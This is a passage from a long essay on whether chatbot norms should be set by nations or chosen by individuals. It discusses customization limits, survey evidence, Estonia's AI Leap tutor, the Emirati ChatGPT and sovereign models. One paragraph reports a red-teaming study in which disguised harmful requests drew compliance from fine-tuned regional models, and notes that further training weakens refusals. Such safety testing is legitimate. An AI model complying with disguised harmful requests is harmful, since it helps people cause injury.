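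*Culturally-attuned AI* comes nearer to supporting group norms. It proposes that AI agents learn their values from the culture in which they operate, rather than from a universal code. Schmer-Galunder, who is just as critical of Western assumptions, denies that anyone can infer values from behaviour in this way. The proposal also poses a danger to internal minorities, because a system that learns from the majority's behaviour will learn how the majority treats them.

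The authorship charge therefore mainly supports changing who writes the universal norms. A content moderator in Nairobi could have a vote on the guidelines she applies, and people from every region could sit on a body that can reverse a company's decision. The charge also supports group norms where a rule mostly affects one people's own institutions, as with the Ghanaian tutor's lessons. It does not support a ministry that wants accurate answers about gay rights removed as Western, because the resident who asked the question had no more part in writing the ministry's rule than the company's.

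The case is harder if a fairly chosen assembly of the world's users votes against giving her a full answer. This could happen, since most people in many countries disapprove of homosexuality. A cosmopolitan who cares only that the people who write the norms are fairly chosen would have to accept the result. One who thinks that each person has a claim to accurate information would not let the assembly override that claim, but would then have to persuade the majority that this limit is more than another rule somebody else wrote for them.

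## 2023–2026: Customization by each user instead of norms for each people

Any assembly that votes on a universal norm leaves some people with a rule they dislike. Customization avoids many of these votes by letting each person adjust the model within limits that apply to everyone. A devout woman in Jakarta could have a chatbot that assumes she prays, her atheist brother could have one that doesn't, and neither would need other Indonesians to agree. The idea appeals to cosmopolitans because it treats individuals rather than peoples as the basic unit, and to admirers of Waldron's patchwork life because it lets people mix traditions as they like.

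### From shared defaults to personal settings

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) appeared less than three months after ChatGPT launched. It promised a tool "customizable by each user up to limits defined by society", even if some of its output offended other people or OpenAI itself. The company's stated reason was that making every decision alone, or building a single system for everyone, would break its promise to avoid an undue concentration of power. It also warned that customization without limits would help malicious users and produce sycophantic models that repeat people's existing beliefs.

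The post did not explain which society would define the limits. Three months later, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding AI rules democratically, "within the bounds defined by the law". It did not specify which of the world's nearly two hundred national legal systems would set those bounds.

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) at the Oxford Internet Institute argued that companies were already personalizing their models, but to suit paid raters rather than users. They noted that developers usually relied on the preferences of fewer than 100 raters, most of them in the United States. In one project, five contractors supplied half of the data. They called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and suggested that a model should learn from the feedback of the person who uses it.

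One proposal divided control into three tiers. National or supranational authorities would set restrictions that nobody could change. The AI company could then add its own restrictions or requirements, and each user would adjust whatever was left.

Nations therefore keep a large say under this proposal. The resident who asks about gay rights could choose a warmer tone or a shorter answer, but if her country's law forbids the answer, the top tier blocks it regardless of her settings. A cosmopolitan who favours customization still has to argue for a human-rights limit on what governments may put in that tier.

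A year later, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, gave the idea a mathematical form. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far, which we can write as p(next word | words so far). A personalized model also takes the user into account:

p(next word | words so far, user)

A group-specific norm would put the user's nation in the place of the user, so every member would get the same adjustment.

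Kirk and colleagues compare the personalized model to a bespoke suit. They hope, among other benefits, that such a model would stop treating American customs as normal, for example when someone asks what a wedding looks like. But the company would have to collect more personal information, and could sort people into crude types without their consent. They add that a model that infers people's wishes from their behaviour may not give them what they would choose on reflection.

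### What a user can change in 2026

By 2026, users could change most aspects of ChatGPT's manner. OpenAI let them set the tone, depth, format and even point of view of its answers, within hard rules that mostly forbade help with things like catastrophic harm, physical injury and breaking the law.

Users can also override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity, but only by asking explicitly. A Catholic can request only the case against divorce, but the model should not guess her religion from her tone and then give her a one-sided answer. OpenAI says it doesn't want to train models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society, because the company would then be judging morality on a very broad scale. In its example, a model helps a user plan a tobacco company without asking for an ethical justification.

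Anthropic and Google have also let users of their chatbots save standing instructions. Adults using these products at home can now choose for themselves many of the things a national norm might set, such as forms of address or assumptions about religion.

### How well does nationality predict values?

If nearly all Indonesians wanted the same things from a chatbot, an Indonesian norm would suit them and save them the trouble of adjusting it. If they disagreed with each other as much as with foreigners, their nationality would tell a developer almost nothing. The usual way to find out is to calculate how much of the variation in people's answers lies between countries:

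share between countries = between ÷ (between + within)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. "Between" is the variance of the countries' averages, and "within" is the average variance among people in the same country. Suppose four people in each of two countries rate the importance of obedience from 0 to 10.

| Country | Ratings | Average | Variance within the country |
|---|---|---|---|
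| A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7 | 5 |

Each country's average is 1 point away from the overall average of 6, so the variance between countries is 1. The share is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17 per cent. If we pair each person in A with each person in B, the person from B rates obedience higher in ten of the sixteen pairs, the person from A rates it higher in three, and three are ties. Nationality gives us a hint about someone's view, but we would often be wrong if we relied on it.

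Suppose instead that the ratings were 4, 4, 6 and 6 in A, and 6, 6, 8 and 8 in B. The averages are still 5 and 7, but the variance within each country is only 1, so the share of variance that lies between countries rises to 50 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the gap between two national averages alone how well nationality predicts what a person thinks.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked at three sets of surveys, covering 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity seemed likely to be specific to particular cultures. This counts against national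 norms, but it doesn't obviously favour customization either, because a single default is enough where people everywhere agree.

In 2016, the management scholars Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman estimated this more directly by combining 558 studies of cultural values. They found that about 80 per cent of the variation lay within countries, leaving about 20 per cent between them, which is close to the first example above.

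Defenders of national culture can cite Akaliyski and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that nations shape values more than demographic differences within countries or religions that cross borders do. This is compatible with the 80 per cent figure. In the first example, if men and women had the same average in each country, nationality would be a much better predictor than sex but would still leave five sixths of the variation unexplained.

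### Europeans compared with ten models

Evidence from August 2026 gives defenders of national norms more support. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used answers to questions about values and opinions from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They put the same questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer. They then scored how closely each person agreed with each model. If a question has five options and a person picks 2 while the model picks 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

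Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least. Their average scores differed by 0.0896, or about one step on a question with eleven options. The largest demographic gap, between religious denominations, was 0.051, and the gap between men and women was less than 0.01. Comparing extremes slightly overstates the effect of country relative to demographics, because the highest and lowest of thirty countries will tend to be further apart than two sexes or a handful of age groups.

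The other results don't have that problem. Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that each country had roughly the same mix of people, and the differences between countries hardly changed. Country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variance in people's scores, depending on the model, which was at least as much as all 15 demographic factors together.

These figures measure how closely people agree with a model, not which values they hold. If the model answers 5, people who answer 3 and 7 get the same score although they disagree with each other. So we cannot infer from the variance in these scores what share of the variance in values lies between countries.

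For most models, country explained much less of the variance on the 21 questions about abstract values, such as tradition and security, than on the full set, which added opinions on matters like trust in the United Nations, climate change and gay rights. Nationality seems to predict people's basic values less well than their views on public controversies, which governments that want national chatbots care a great deal about. Even so, country and demographics together left more than half of the variance unexplained for every model.

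### Disagreement inside five countries

Other studies asked people to choose between answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot in their own language, with four possible replies to each. A reply to someone who had lost a loved one, for instance, might draw on faith or offer secular comfort.

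Most of the analysis concerned two dimensions, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. Most people in each country were near the middle, but a substantial number fell on each side of both dimensions. An Indian norm that favoured tradition would therefore misrepresent many Indians. Some of the spread is probably due to chance, since each person's position on a dimension depended on only a few choices.

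Zhang and colleagues also gave the requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive replies, and they matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. The team, most of whom worked at Meta, then asked people in the same five countries to compare chatbot replies. They published the 233,319 comparisons as the *Community Alignment* dataset, which developers can use to train models for people with different preferences.

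In *Whose Norms?* (2026), Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea studied conflicts between a local custom and a personal wish. At an Indian dinner, for example, guests are supposed to wait for the host, but one guest would like to start while the food is hot. Two hundred people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States made 4,098 judgments about 63 such situations, saying what they would do and what would be socially appropriate.

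Participants agreed with each other least about situations in their own country, perhaps because insiders know more exceptions to a custom while outsiders rely on a simple idea of the place. So when a company writes norms for a country it doesn't know well, its staff may agree easily because they are all outsiders. Still, the country where a situation took place predicted participants' choices better than anything else, and their age and sex made no significant difference. The study was small, and it did not allow for compromises, such as asking the host for permission to start.

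When Borah and colleagues tested models on a larger set of situations, the models allowed personal wishes more often in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian, East Asian or Middle Eastern ones. A guest in Delhi could thus be told to follow the custom, while a guest in Chicago is told she may do as she likes, even though nobody wrote a norm for either country. One small model from Mistral almost always recommended the custom, even when both host and guest wanted to ignore it.

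### When a model relies on the country's name

Research from September 2026 suggests that it would work badly if a developer tried to avoid all this by telling the model a user's nationality, age, job and so on, and having it work out her values. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two models answer 42 survey questions as if they were particular Europeans, using profiles of 685 real people from each of 30 countries, and compared the models' answers with those people's own.

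When the profile contained only sex, age and birth year, the models' national averages had almost no relation to the real ones. For the main model, the typical correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and adding education, income, politics and other details brought no consistent improvement.

Within each country, the models barely predicted how one person's answers would differ from another's. In the main experiment, the typical correlation between a person's simulated and real answers never rose above 0.03. A simple statistical formula that used five demographic facts and was fitted to the real answers reached 0.21. That still explains only about 4 per cent of the variation among compatriots (0.21 squared), so a long list of demographic groups is not a good substitute for asking someone what she thinks.

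Wang used small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a frontier model might do better. The models were also asked to imitate survey respondents, not to advise them. But the result shows how a model can seem accurate about Bulgaria while giving every Bulgarian much the same answer. It also suggests that customization should rely on what users tell the model, because inferring their values from their nationality amounts to applying a national norm.

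### Users who never change the settings

Customization does little for people who never change the settings, and there are probably many of them. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that far more employees of an American company saved for retirement once the company enrolled them automatically, although anyone could still opt out. Whoever writes a chatbot's defaults will have similar influence over what most of its users read.

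Minorities may also have to put more effort into changing the defaults, Kirk and colleagues note, because they may need more personalization than other users. For example, the woman in Jakarta has to explain herself to the app before it suits her, while a secular professional in Boston can use it as it is.

The best reply is to ask every new user a few questions in their own language. For users who skip them, the company could start with a local default that anyone can change with one request. Local people could help write this default, which would give a people a modest say without giving its dissenters less than others get. This fits the evidence fairly well, since nationality is a reasonable first guess on some subjects, as long as the user can correct it.

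### Limits that no user can change

Someone still has to decide what users cannot customize. Critics can fairly say that customization doesn't settle the dispute between peoples and persons but moves it to the question of who sets those limits. OpenAI's phrase "limits defined by society" could mean limits set by a national parliament, a world assembly or the company's own staff.

But customization leaves far fewer things to dispute. The three peoples in the earlier example could not agree on whether models should show a picture that one religion forbids. If each user can choose to see it, see a warning first or never see it, the peoples don't need to vote on it. Some members of the offended religion may want the picture hidden from everyone, and they would not get their way. A cosmopolitan would answer that their wishes about what other people see should count for less than those people's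 own wishes.

The remaining disputes are the hardest ones, such as which information a state may forbid. Others concern the rules of public institutions. A benefits office can't let each claimant choose the rules for assessing claims, so citizens still have to make those rules together.

### Settings that affect other people

A man might set his model to write threatening messages to his former wife. She did not choose the setting, and her claim to protection does not depend on where either of them lives. Cases like this support a universal limit more than they support national control.

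Personal settings cannot meet some peoples' requests. If an Aboriginal community keeps certain ceremonial knowledge for its initiates, it gains little when its own members tell their chatbots not to repeat that knowledge, because it is worried about everyone else's chatbots. The community needs a universal norm, or at least a hearing before the people who write one.

Polarization is harder to address because no single setting causes it. Kirk and colleagues fear that personalized models could divide people into echo chambers. If every Danish voter had a model that argued from that voter's own convictions, Danes might lose the shared facts that Miller thought a democracy needs. Danes already read different newspapers, but a private model that flatters its user could make the problem worse. The natural remedy is to let users vary tone and emphasis while the facts stay the same. OpenAI's rules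 don't go quite that far, since users can explicitly ask for a different factual stance. A company could make such requests expire at the end of the conversation, so that they don't keep affecting answers after the user has forgotten them.

### Settings chosen under pressure

A husband can demand to see his wife's settings, and a government can require every phone sold in the country to come with the settings it prefers. A saved preference could also endanger the resident who asks about gay rights. If her brother borrows her phone and finds that she has told her chatbot she is gay, the setting has harmed her more than a refusal to answer would have.

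Defenders of customization can reply that national norms do not solve this, because they impose the restriction on everyone without any need for pressure. That is true, but a fixed universal norm would protect her better than either national norms or customization. Secret ballots work partly because voters can't prove how they voted, which makes it pointless to threaten them. In the same way, if no setting could switch off accurate answers about the law, nobody could make her switch them off. She would also need a way to ask questions without leaving a record. So a cosmopolitan who cares about individual choice has a reason to keep a few things out of the settings. Parents of young children are a different case, and OpenAI's principles for teenagers apply whatever the user prefers.

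### Whose idea of choice?

Finally, some people may object to having their values treated as settings. A believer who regards prayer as a duty may dislike an app that lists her religion alongside font size and tone of voice. The options can also be narrow. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, the set included at least one traditional reply only 15 per cent of the time on average. Users cannot choose an answer that the model hardly ever offers, so developers cannot learn from their choices that they wanted it.

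The narrowness has a partial remedy. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent. The models could write the traditional replies but rarely did so by default. Letting people describe what they want in their own words would also help, because developers in California would not have to think of every option in advance.

People who object to choice itself are harder to answer. The best reply is that a person may choose to let others decide for them. A believer could adopt settings written by her mosque and never look at them again, and a village could publish settings approved by its elders. People who value obedience could then have a model that reflects that value, and nobody would have to give up their community's norms.

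A defender of the community may object that a norm anyone can drop is only advice. That is probably right for some practices, such as a day of rest, which is different when the whole town keeps it in a way that a private setting cannot reproduce. But a chatbot's answer to one person's question is seldom like that. The believer can keep her settings even if her brother uses different ones, and her community would need a reason that he could be expected to accept to justify changing his.

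## 2025–2026: Governments obtain their own versions of global models

While users were adjusting their own chatbots, governments started asking for versions of the same models to use in schools and ministries. OpenAI (2025) set up OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offered to help partner countries build data centres and fund start-ups, and to give their citizens a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. The company described this as AI "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country".

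Under the other terms, OpenAI would coordinate the partnerships with the US government, and partners would also invest in Stargate, its data-centre project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI invited countries to get in touch through their representatives in the United States or its own offices abroad. A people without a state, such as the Sámi, has no embassy in Washington, so it could benefit only if some government asked on its behalf.

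OpenAI called its offer "democratic AI", by which it meant, among other things, that people should be free to choose how they direct AI and that governments should not use it to amass control. OpenAI did not limit the offer to democracies. By May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), its education programme for governments included Estonia, Greece and Slovakia, but also Jordan, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Whether a government's version counts as democratic AI therefore depends on what OpenAI lets that government change.

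### What a local version may change

OpenAI published its localization policy on 6 February 2026. Its red lines rule out persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation, large-scale exclusion and the erosion of people's participation in civic processes. OpenAI also promises to keep the balance of facts the same everywhere and to make safety-critical information easy for users to get, but these promises cover only products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT.

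If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the response must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also point out anything it has added. The resident who asks about gay rights might read that her answer omits information about marriage abroad because national law forbids promoting same-sex relationships. She would then know there was more to find elsewhere, whereas if the model had left it out silently, she might have thought she had the whole answer.

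A notice does not restore the balance, though. If ChatGPT gives her the arguments against same-sex marriage and leaves out the arguments for it, the answer is still one-sided. How often this happens depends on which laws OpenAI obeys, and the policy sets no test for those laws apart from the red lines. A ban on publishing bomb recipes and a ban on insulting the president are both legal requirements. Someone at OpenAI has to decide whether the second erodes civic participation, which is a political judgment about another country. The promises can also conflict. If a government banned discussion of a disease outbreak, ChatGPT could not both obey and give people easy access to safety-critical information.

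OpenAI's rule on balance is quite demanding where no law is involved. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4 answer stating that Japan and South Korea dispute the ownership of the Dokdo islands. The answer contradicted the South Korean government's position and encouraged Korean efforts to build a model at home. Under OpenAI's policy, a Korean ChatGPT could use the Korean name for the islands and explain Seoul's position in polished Korean, but it could not leave out the Japanese claim. That seems right even from a Korean point of view, because a student in Seoul who has never heard Japan's claim is badly placed to argue against it.

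### Adapting a model without rebuilding it

A language model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers. A developer who wants an Estonian tutor can take a trained model and train it further on examples of good tutoring in Estonian, which shifts the numbers slightly so that similar replies become more likely.

An especially cheap method, which Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2021 as low-rank adaptation, leaves the original numbers alone and trains a small addition to them. Suppose W is one of the model's tables of numbers, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapted model replaces it with

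W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. W contains about 16.8 million numbers. B and A together contain 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. A developer could keep one W for the whole world and store a small B and A for each country. OpenAI may do something similar, since Albergotti writes that it adds new layers to its model, though he does not name the technique.

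Low costs help small peoples, since a version for a million speakers no longer needs the budget for a whole new model. They help just as much when a ministry wants to promote a political line. In both cases the supplier keeps the underlying model, so the customer depends on the supplier for every later improvement.

### Estonia's student tutor

Estonia began its AI Leap programme in 2025. Most of the country's upper secondary students were already using commercial chatbots, often to get homework done quickly, and the government wanted to offer them something better for learning. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes the resulting application, which OpenAI built with researchers at the University of Tartu. If a student requests an essay on the Greek gods, the application asks what the essay is for and whether she is short of time, whereas ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay.

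Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for the application's behaviour, such as whether it helps students plan and prompts them to catch their own mistakes. The developers keep testing the application against these criteria and adjust it when it falls short. The Estonian side also insisted that nobody use students' conversations to train the underlying model, and that the application recognize signs of distress and direct students to Estonian support services. According to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, the Estonian Language Institute helps refine both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which teachers in the programme also use.

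Local people therefore wrote binding rules for OpenAI's model while the product was being developed. Schools also have some control. Euronews (2026) reports that principals lead the programme in their own schools and teachers decide how much to use the application.

Estonia could set conditions, including where OpenAI and Google store the data, but it had few suppliers to choose from. An education ministry official quoted in The Innovator's *Focus On AI* said that Estonia had begun negotiating with the French company Mistral, but that Mistral's product could not yet do what the ministry wanted.

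The contract with OpenAI ends in February 2027. ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform* reports that the AI Leap foundation is looking for a provider for March 2027 to August 2028. The tender gives Estonia some leverage, because OpenAI could lose the work. Estonia could presumably take the psychologists' criteria and the school curriculum to a new supplier, but probably not what OpenAI's model learned from its extra training.

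Students have been harder to convince. OpenAI's figure of more than 20,000 students reached appears to be a count of licences. Apolitical counted 7,700 activated accounts in March 2026, with just under half in use each week. By the autumn, about 3,200 students were using the application weekly, or one in six of those with a licence, which the foundation considers solid for a trial. Some students told the Estonian news site Delfi that they preferred ordinary ChatGPT because it just gives them the answer. Nobody yet knows whether students who use the application learn more, but the University of Tartu and Stanford University are studying this in a randomized trial.

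### Whose values does the tutor teach?

AI Leap commissioned an independent analysis from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which identified 12 risks. One is "value drift", the possibility that an application controlled by a foreign company will convey values that conflict with the Estonian state's. In *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom*, the philosopher Margit Sutrop explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. A model may repeatedly choose the same kinds of examples or frame problems in the same way, and students gradually absorb the assumptions behind them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* raises a similar concern about small changes to cultural narratives. Both are warnings so far, and neither measures effects on students.

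Sutrop, who led the analysis with Katrin Laas-Mikko, wants human rights protected and wants Estonians to make the other important value choices openly and democratically instead of accepting a foreign company's defaults. She does not want the state to program one moral doctrine into the tutor. Her position is close to the authorship argument from the 1990s debates, but with human rights as a limit, which cosmopolitans would also insist on.

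She demands more democracy than Estonia has provided. Psychologists wrote the 19 criteria, and a foundation runs the programme. A change in the law in December 2025 gave schools a legal basis for using AI in lessons, but voters can influence the tutor's content only through the ministry, which they can vote out. Most countries write school syllabuses this way, and few people call them illegitimate for that reason.

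Sutrop thinks teachers still see too little of how their students learn with the tutor, but the new tender bars teachers, schools and administrators from reading the content of conversations. Internal minorities, such as a gay student in a small town, have a strong interest in keeping that rule. Teachers could probably get much of what they need from a summary of which maths problems a class found difficult.

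### The Emirati version

On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, Albergotti reported that the company was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government's use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict content. The global ChatGPT would stay available in the country, adjusted only where Emirati law prohibits something. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, and runs the country's largest sovereign wealth fund.

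Keeping the two products apart is important. A civil servant who drafts a speech is supposed to follow her government's line, and a program that helps her do so wrongs nobody. If the ministry put the same model on its website to answer residents' questions about their rights, people would get the monarchy's views from what appeared to be a neutral assistant. OpenAI might not count such a service as a consumer product, in which case its promise about the balance of facts would not apply. The red line against manipulation would still apply, but a government could say it was only explaining its policies.

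Local adaptation could also turn into political messaging in schools. The UAE belongs to OpenAI's education programme, which adapts tools for teaching in each country. Albergotti does not report any plan to give pupils the government's political line, but a school tutor would spread it more effectively than a tool for officials, because pupils have less choice about what they use.

The Emirati side also had financial influence that Estonia lacked. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti noted that Abu Dhabi's money might be crucial as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise another $50 billion. OpenAI judges for itself whether a customer has crossed its red lines, and here the customer has close ties to an investor, though this does not show that OpenAI made any concessions.

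Albergotti doubts that governments will control AI as well as they controlled social media. Models behave somewhat unpredictably, users find ways around restrictions, and people can run small open models on a phone without anyone's permission. Dissidents could distribute their own models. This lets some residents avoid government controls, mainly those with the skill to run such a model and the courage to keep it on their phone.

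### Government, citizens and residents

The United Nations estimated in 2020 that migrants made up about 88 per cent of the UAE's population, which left roughly 12 per cent who were Emirati citizens. Citizens do not choose the government either. They elect half of the Federal National Council, a forty-member advisory body that cannot overrule the government, and only those whom the rulers have put on the electoral roll may vote. In 2023 the roll had about 399,000 names in a country of some ten million people, or about 4 per cent of residents.

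When the UAE government gets its own model, it gains a say over the model's norms. Emirati citizens might approve of the result, and many would surely welcome a chatbot that speaks their dialect, but the deal includes no way to find out whether they like the rest of the model's behavior. A Filipino nurse in Dubai has even less influence than they do, although she lives under the same laws and may encounter the model whenever she deals with a government office.

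A liberal nationalist could answer that the nurse is not a member of the people and came as an adult, knowing the terms. But her son may have been born in Dubai, and he will usually not become a citizen however long he stays. He has no other country in any practical sense, and the argument from self-determination does not explain why other people's rules should decide what he may read.

Estonia has a smaller gap of the same kind. Roughly 60,000 residents, most of them Russian speakers, are stateless and cannot vote in national elections. In the 2021 census, more than a quarter of the population reported Russian as their first language. The tutor answers only in Estonian except in language lessons, so a Russian speaker in the mostly Russian-speaking city of Narva gets less help from it than a classmate who grew up with Estonian, and less than he would get from ordinary ChatGPT in Russian.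 The government can argue that this teaches him the language he will need at university. Anna Stilz, who wants a government to support all the cultures on its territory, would probably ask why the tutor can't explain a hard physics problem in Russian once he has tried in Estonian.

### What each side could accept

A liberal nationalist should approve of much in the Estonian version of ChatGPT. It supports a small language in schools, which shape children, and Estonians wrote many of its rules. A cosmopolitan has little reason to object. The tutor won't give students a finished essay, but the reason relates to their being students and would apply equally in Lisbon. Students can also use ordinary ChatGPT, and most seem to do so.

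In the UAE case, cosmopolitans and those who would give peoples a say agree more than one might expect. Both can welcome a model that uses the local dialect. Making the model follow a political line in its answers to the public fails David Miller's standard, which requires that people be free to debate and revise their national identity. It also fails the cosmopolitan standard, because it treats residents as an audience to manage. A Rawlsian would first want to know whether the country consults its members well enough to count as a decent people.

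Liberal nationalists and cosmopolitans disagree about the information that the global ChatGPT omits for legal reasons. Some liberal nationalists could accept a labelled omission if an elected parliament had passed the law and the courts could review it. A cosmopolitan would still ask how the omission can be justified to the person who gets less information. She would prefer OpenAI's policy of telling users about omissions to a secret one, but would also want the company to publish a list of the laws under which it has removed information in each country. Each user sees only her own notices, while a list would let outsiders see whether a government was hiding bomb recipes or criticism of itself.

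### Models built at home

A country can avoid depending on OpenAI by training its own model, as China's companies do. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes democracy and freedom as well as patriotism and harmony. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee turned this requirement into tests. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by having the model avoid politics altogether.

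These rules give the Chinese state far more control than any OpenAI customer has, but do not give Chinese users any more say. They also do not ensure that the models have distinctively Chinese values, since Chinese models still lean towards American answers on surveys.

Other countries build models in the hope that they will be more accurate about local life. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested this on ten models with 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, based on sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. The table compares models from five regions with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

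| Language of the questions | Regional model | Its score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B (China) | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| French | Mistral-123B (France) | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (South Korea) | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B (Thailand) | 45.8% | 72.7% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B (Sweden) | 61.4% | 95.1% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o. The comparison is a little unfair to the models in the last two rows, because they are small and the Nordic one comes from Sweden. But both are adaptations of Llama 3, a small model from the American company Meta, which scored 47.1 per cent in Thai and 62.4 per cent in Norwegian before it was adapted. The extra training in local languages did not measurably improve the models' knowledge of these countries.

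Adapting Llama improved one model's writing. On a scale from 1 to 5, native speakers rated the fluency of Typhoon's Thai answers 3.0, compared with 1.0 for the original Llama. They rated the Nordic model's Norwegian 1.3, half of Llama's score. With 15 evaluators for all six languages, small differences mean little, but the Thai difference is large, and Thai speakers would notice it in daily use.

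The results on safety are more worrying. Chae and colleagues disguised ten harmful requests in 75 ways each and tried all 750 versions on the smaller models. Llama 3 complied with 15.6 per cent of them. Models from companies with a mainly domestic reach complied with between 32.2 and 73.6 per cent, and the Thai and Nordic adaptations complied two to three times as often as the model they were adapted from. These models date from 2024 and the researchers used only one method of attack, so the percentages can't be applied to current models. The likely cause is that further training can weaken a model's refusals, which is still a concern for anyone who orders a national version. OpenAI's red lines protect people in Tallinn or Abu Dhabi only if the adapted model still follows them, which a test before release would show.

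Under the culture argument, these findings favour adapting a strong global model over building a weak national one. The Tartu analysis also supports this, since one of its 12 risks is that an application built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure would be worse and less secure than a foreign one. The authorship argument still holds, because a people might reasonably accept somewhat worse answers about its history in return for control over the tutor its children use. Accepting a model that helps a stalker more readily would be harder to justify.

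### Sovereignty as a product

Yew and colleagues argue that companies have turned sovereignty into a product, which they sell as data centres, cloud services and language models labelled "sovereign". They warn that this lets the seller decide what the word means. Following the political scientist Stephen Krasner, they distinguish four meanings: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outsiders from that authority, and recognition by other states.

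A supplier can provide sovereignty in some of these senses but not others, so a buyer who hears only "sovereign AI" may think it has bought all four. Estonia's contract controls where student data goes, which is the first sense, but outsiders still influence the tutor's behaviour because an American company trains the underlying model. The UAE's version would strengthen the government's authority at home while leaving it dependent on the same company.

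Yew and colleagues develop a comparison with oil. In the twentieth century, British and American companies obtained exclusive rights to land in the Middle East through concessions, and gained enough control to undercut the host states' authority over their own territory. They admit that the analogy is imperfect, because oil companies came to take a resource and AI companies say they are bringing one. The arrangements also differ in length. Persia's 1901 concession to William Knox D'Arcy was for sixty years, while Estonia can change its supplier after less than two. But Estonia can switch only if another company can do the job, and it found none in Europe that could when it first looked there.

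Yew and colleagues also recall that sovereignty once belonged to monarchs and the revolutions of the eighteenth century claimed it for the people. Most of what companies now sell as sovereignty goes to governments. The paper mentions an older and quite different claim. Since 1998, First Nations in Canada have claimed ownership and control of data about themselves, and the right to decide who has access to it. They made that claim against their own federal government, the kind of customer that a programme for countries would normally serve.

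## 2026: Does worldwide deployment strengthen the cosmopolitan case?

OpenAI adapted its model for Estonian schools and has worked on a version for the Emirati government, but both versions depend on models it trains for the whole world. Some people think this alone decides the matter in the cosmopolitans' favour. An opinion piece on the American news site Common Dreams (2026) argues that AI crosses national borders, so its governance must too. It compares AI to roads, electricity grids and the internet, all of which came to need public institutions.

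The institutions that govern roads and grids are mostly national, though. Radio waves cross borders too, and governments agree by treaty on who may use which frequencies while each licenses its own stations. A technology that crosses borders may well force countries to coordinate, but it takes a further argument to show that they need the same rules, or that persons rather than peoples should choose them. That argument could start from how hard a model is to split up, how it affects people's lives, or what harm it can do abroad.

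### Dividing one model along borders

Gabriel was cautious about the first of these in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. He wrote only that advanced AI "may well be a global technology" that nobody could easily tailor to each country. His claim has mostly failed as a prediction about what users see, because developers have since found such tailoring fairly easy. For example, OpenAI's models may power both a tutor in Tallinn that won't write a student's essay and a chatbot in Madrid that writes it immediately.

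The argument from worldwide deployment holds up better for the underlying model. Gabriel's comparison with the internet understates the problem, because an internet protocol carries messages for and against gay marriage in the same way, whereas a model's initial training leaves it with habitual ways of describing things. Surveys have found that American and Chinese models lean in much the same direction, so a national version can inherit assumptions that nobody in the country chose.

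This is a good reason for somebody to examine the underlying model, but it doesn't establish who should do so. The countries along the Danube have to share one river, and their governments run it through a joint commission. Even if the world could have only one AI norm on some subject, either delegates of peoples or an assembly of individuals could choose it. Gabriel's argument concerns the resulting norm, so the dispute over who gets a say in choosing it would remain.

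Some norms do fail if even one version lacks them. Suppose 190 countries each have their own version of a model, and each version has a 1 per cent chance of lacking the safeguard against helping someone make a nerve agent. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one version lacks it is

1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.85.

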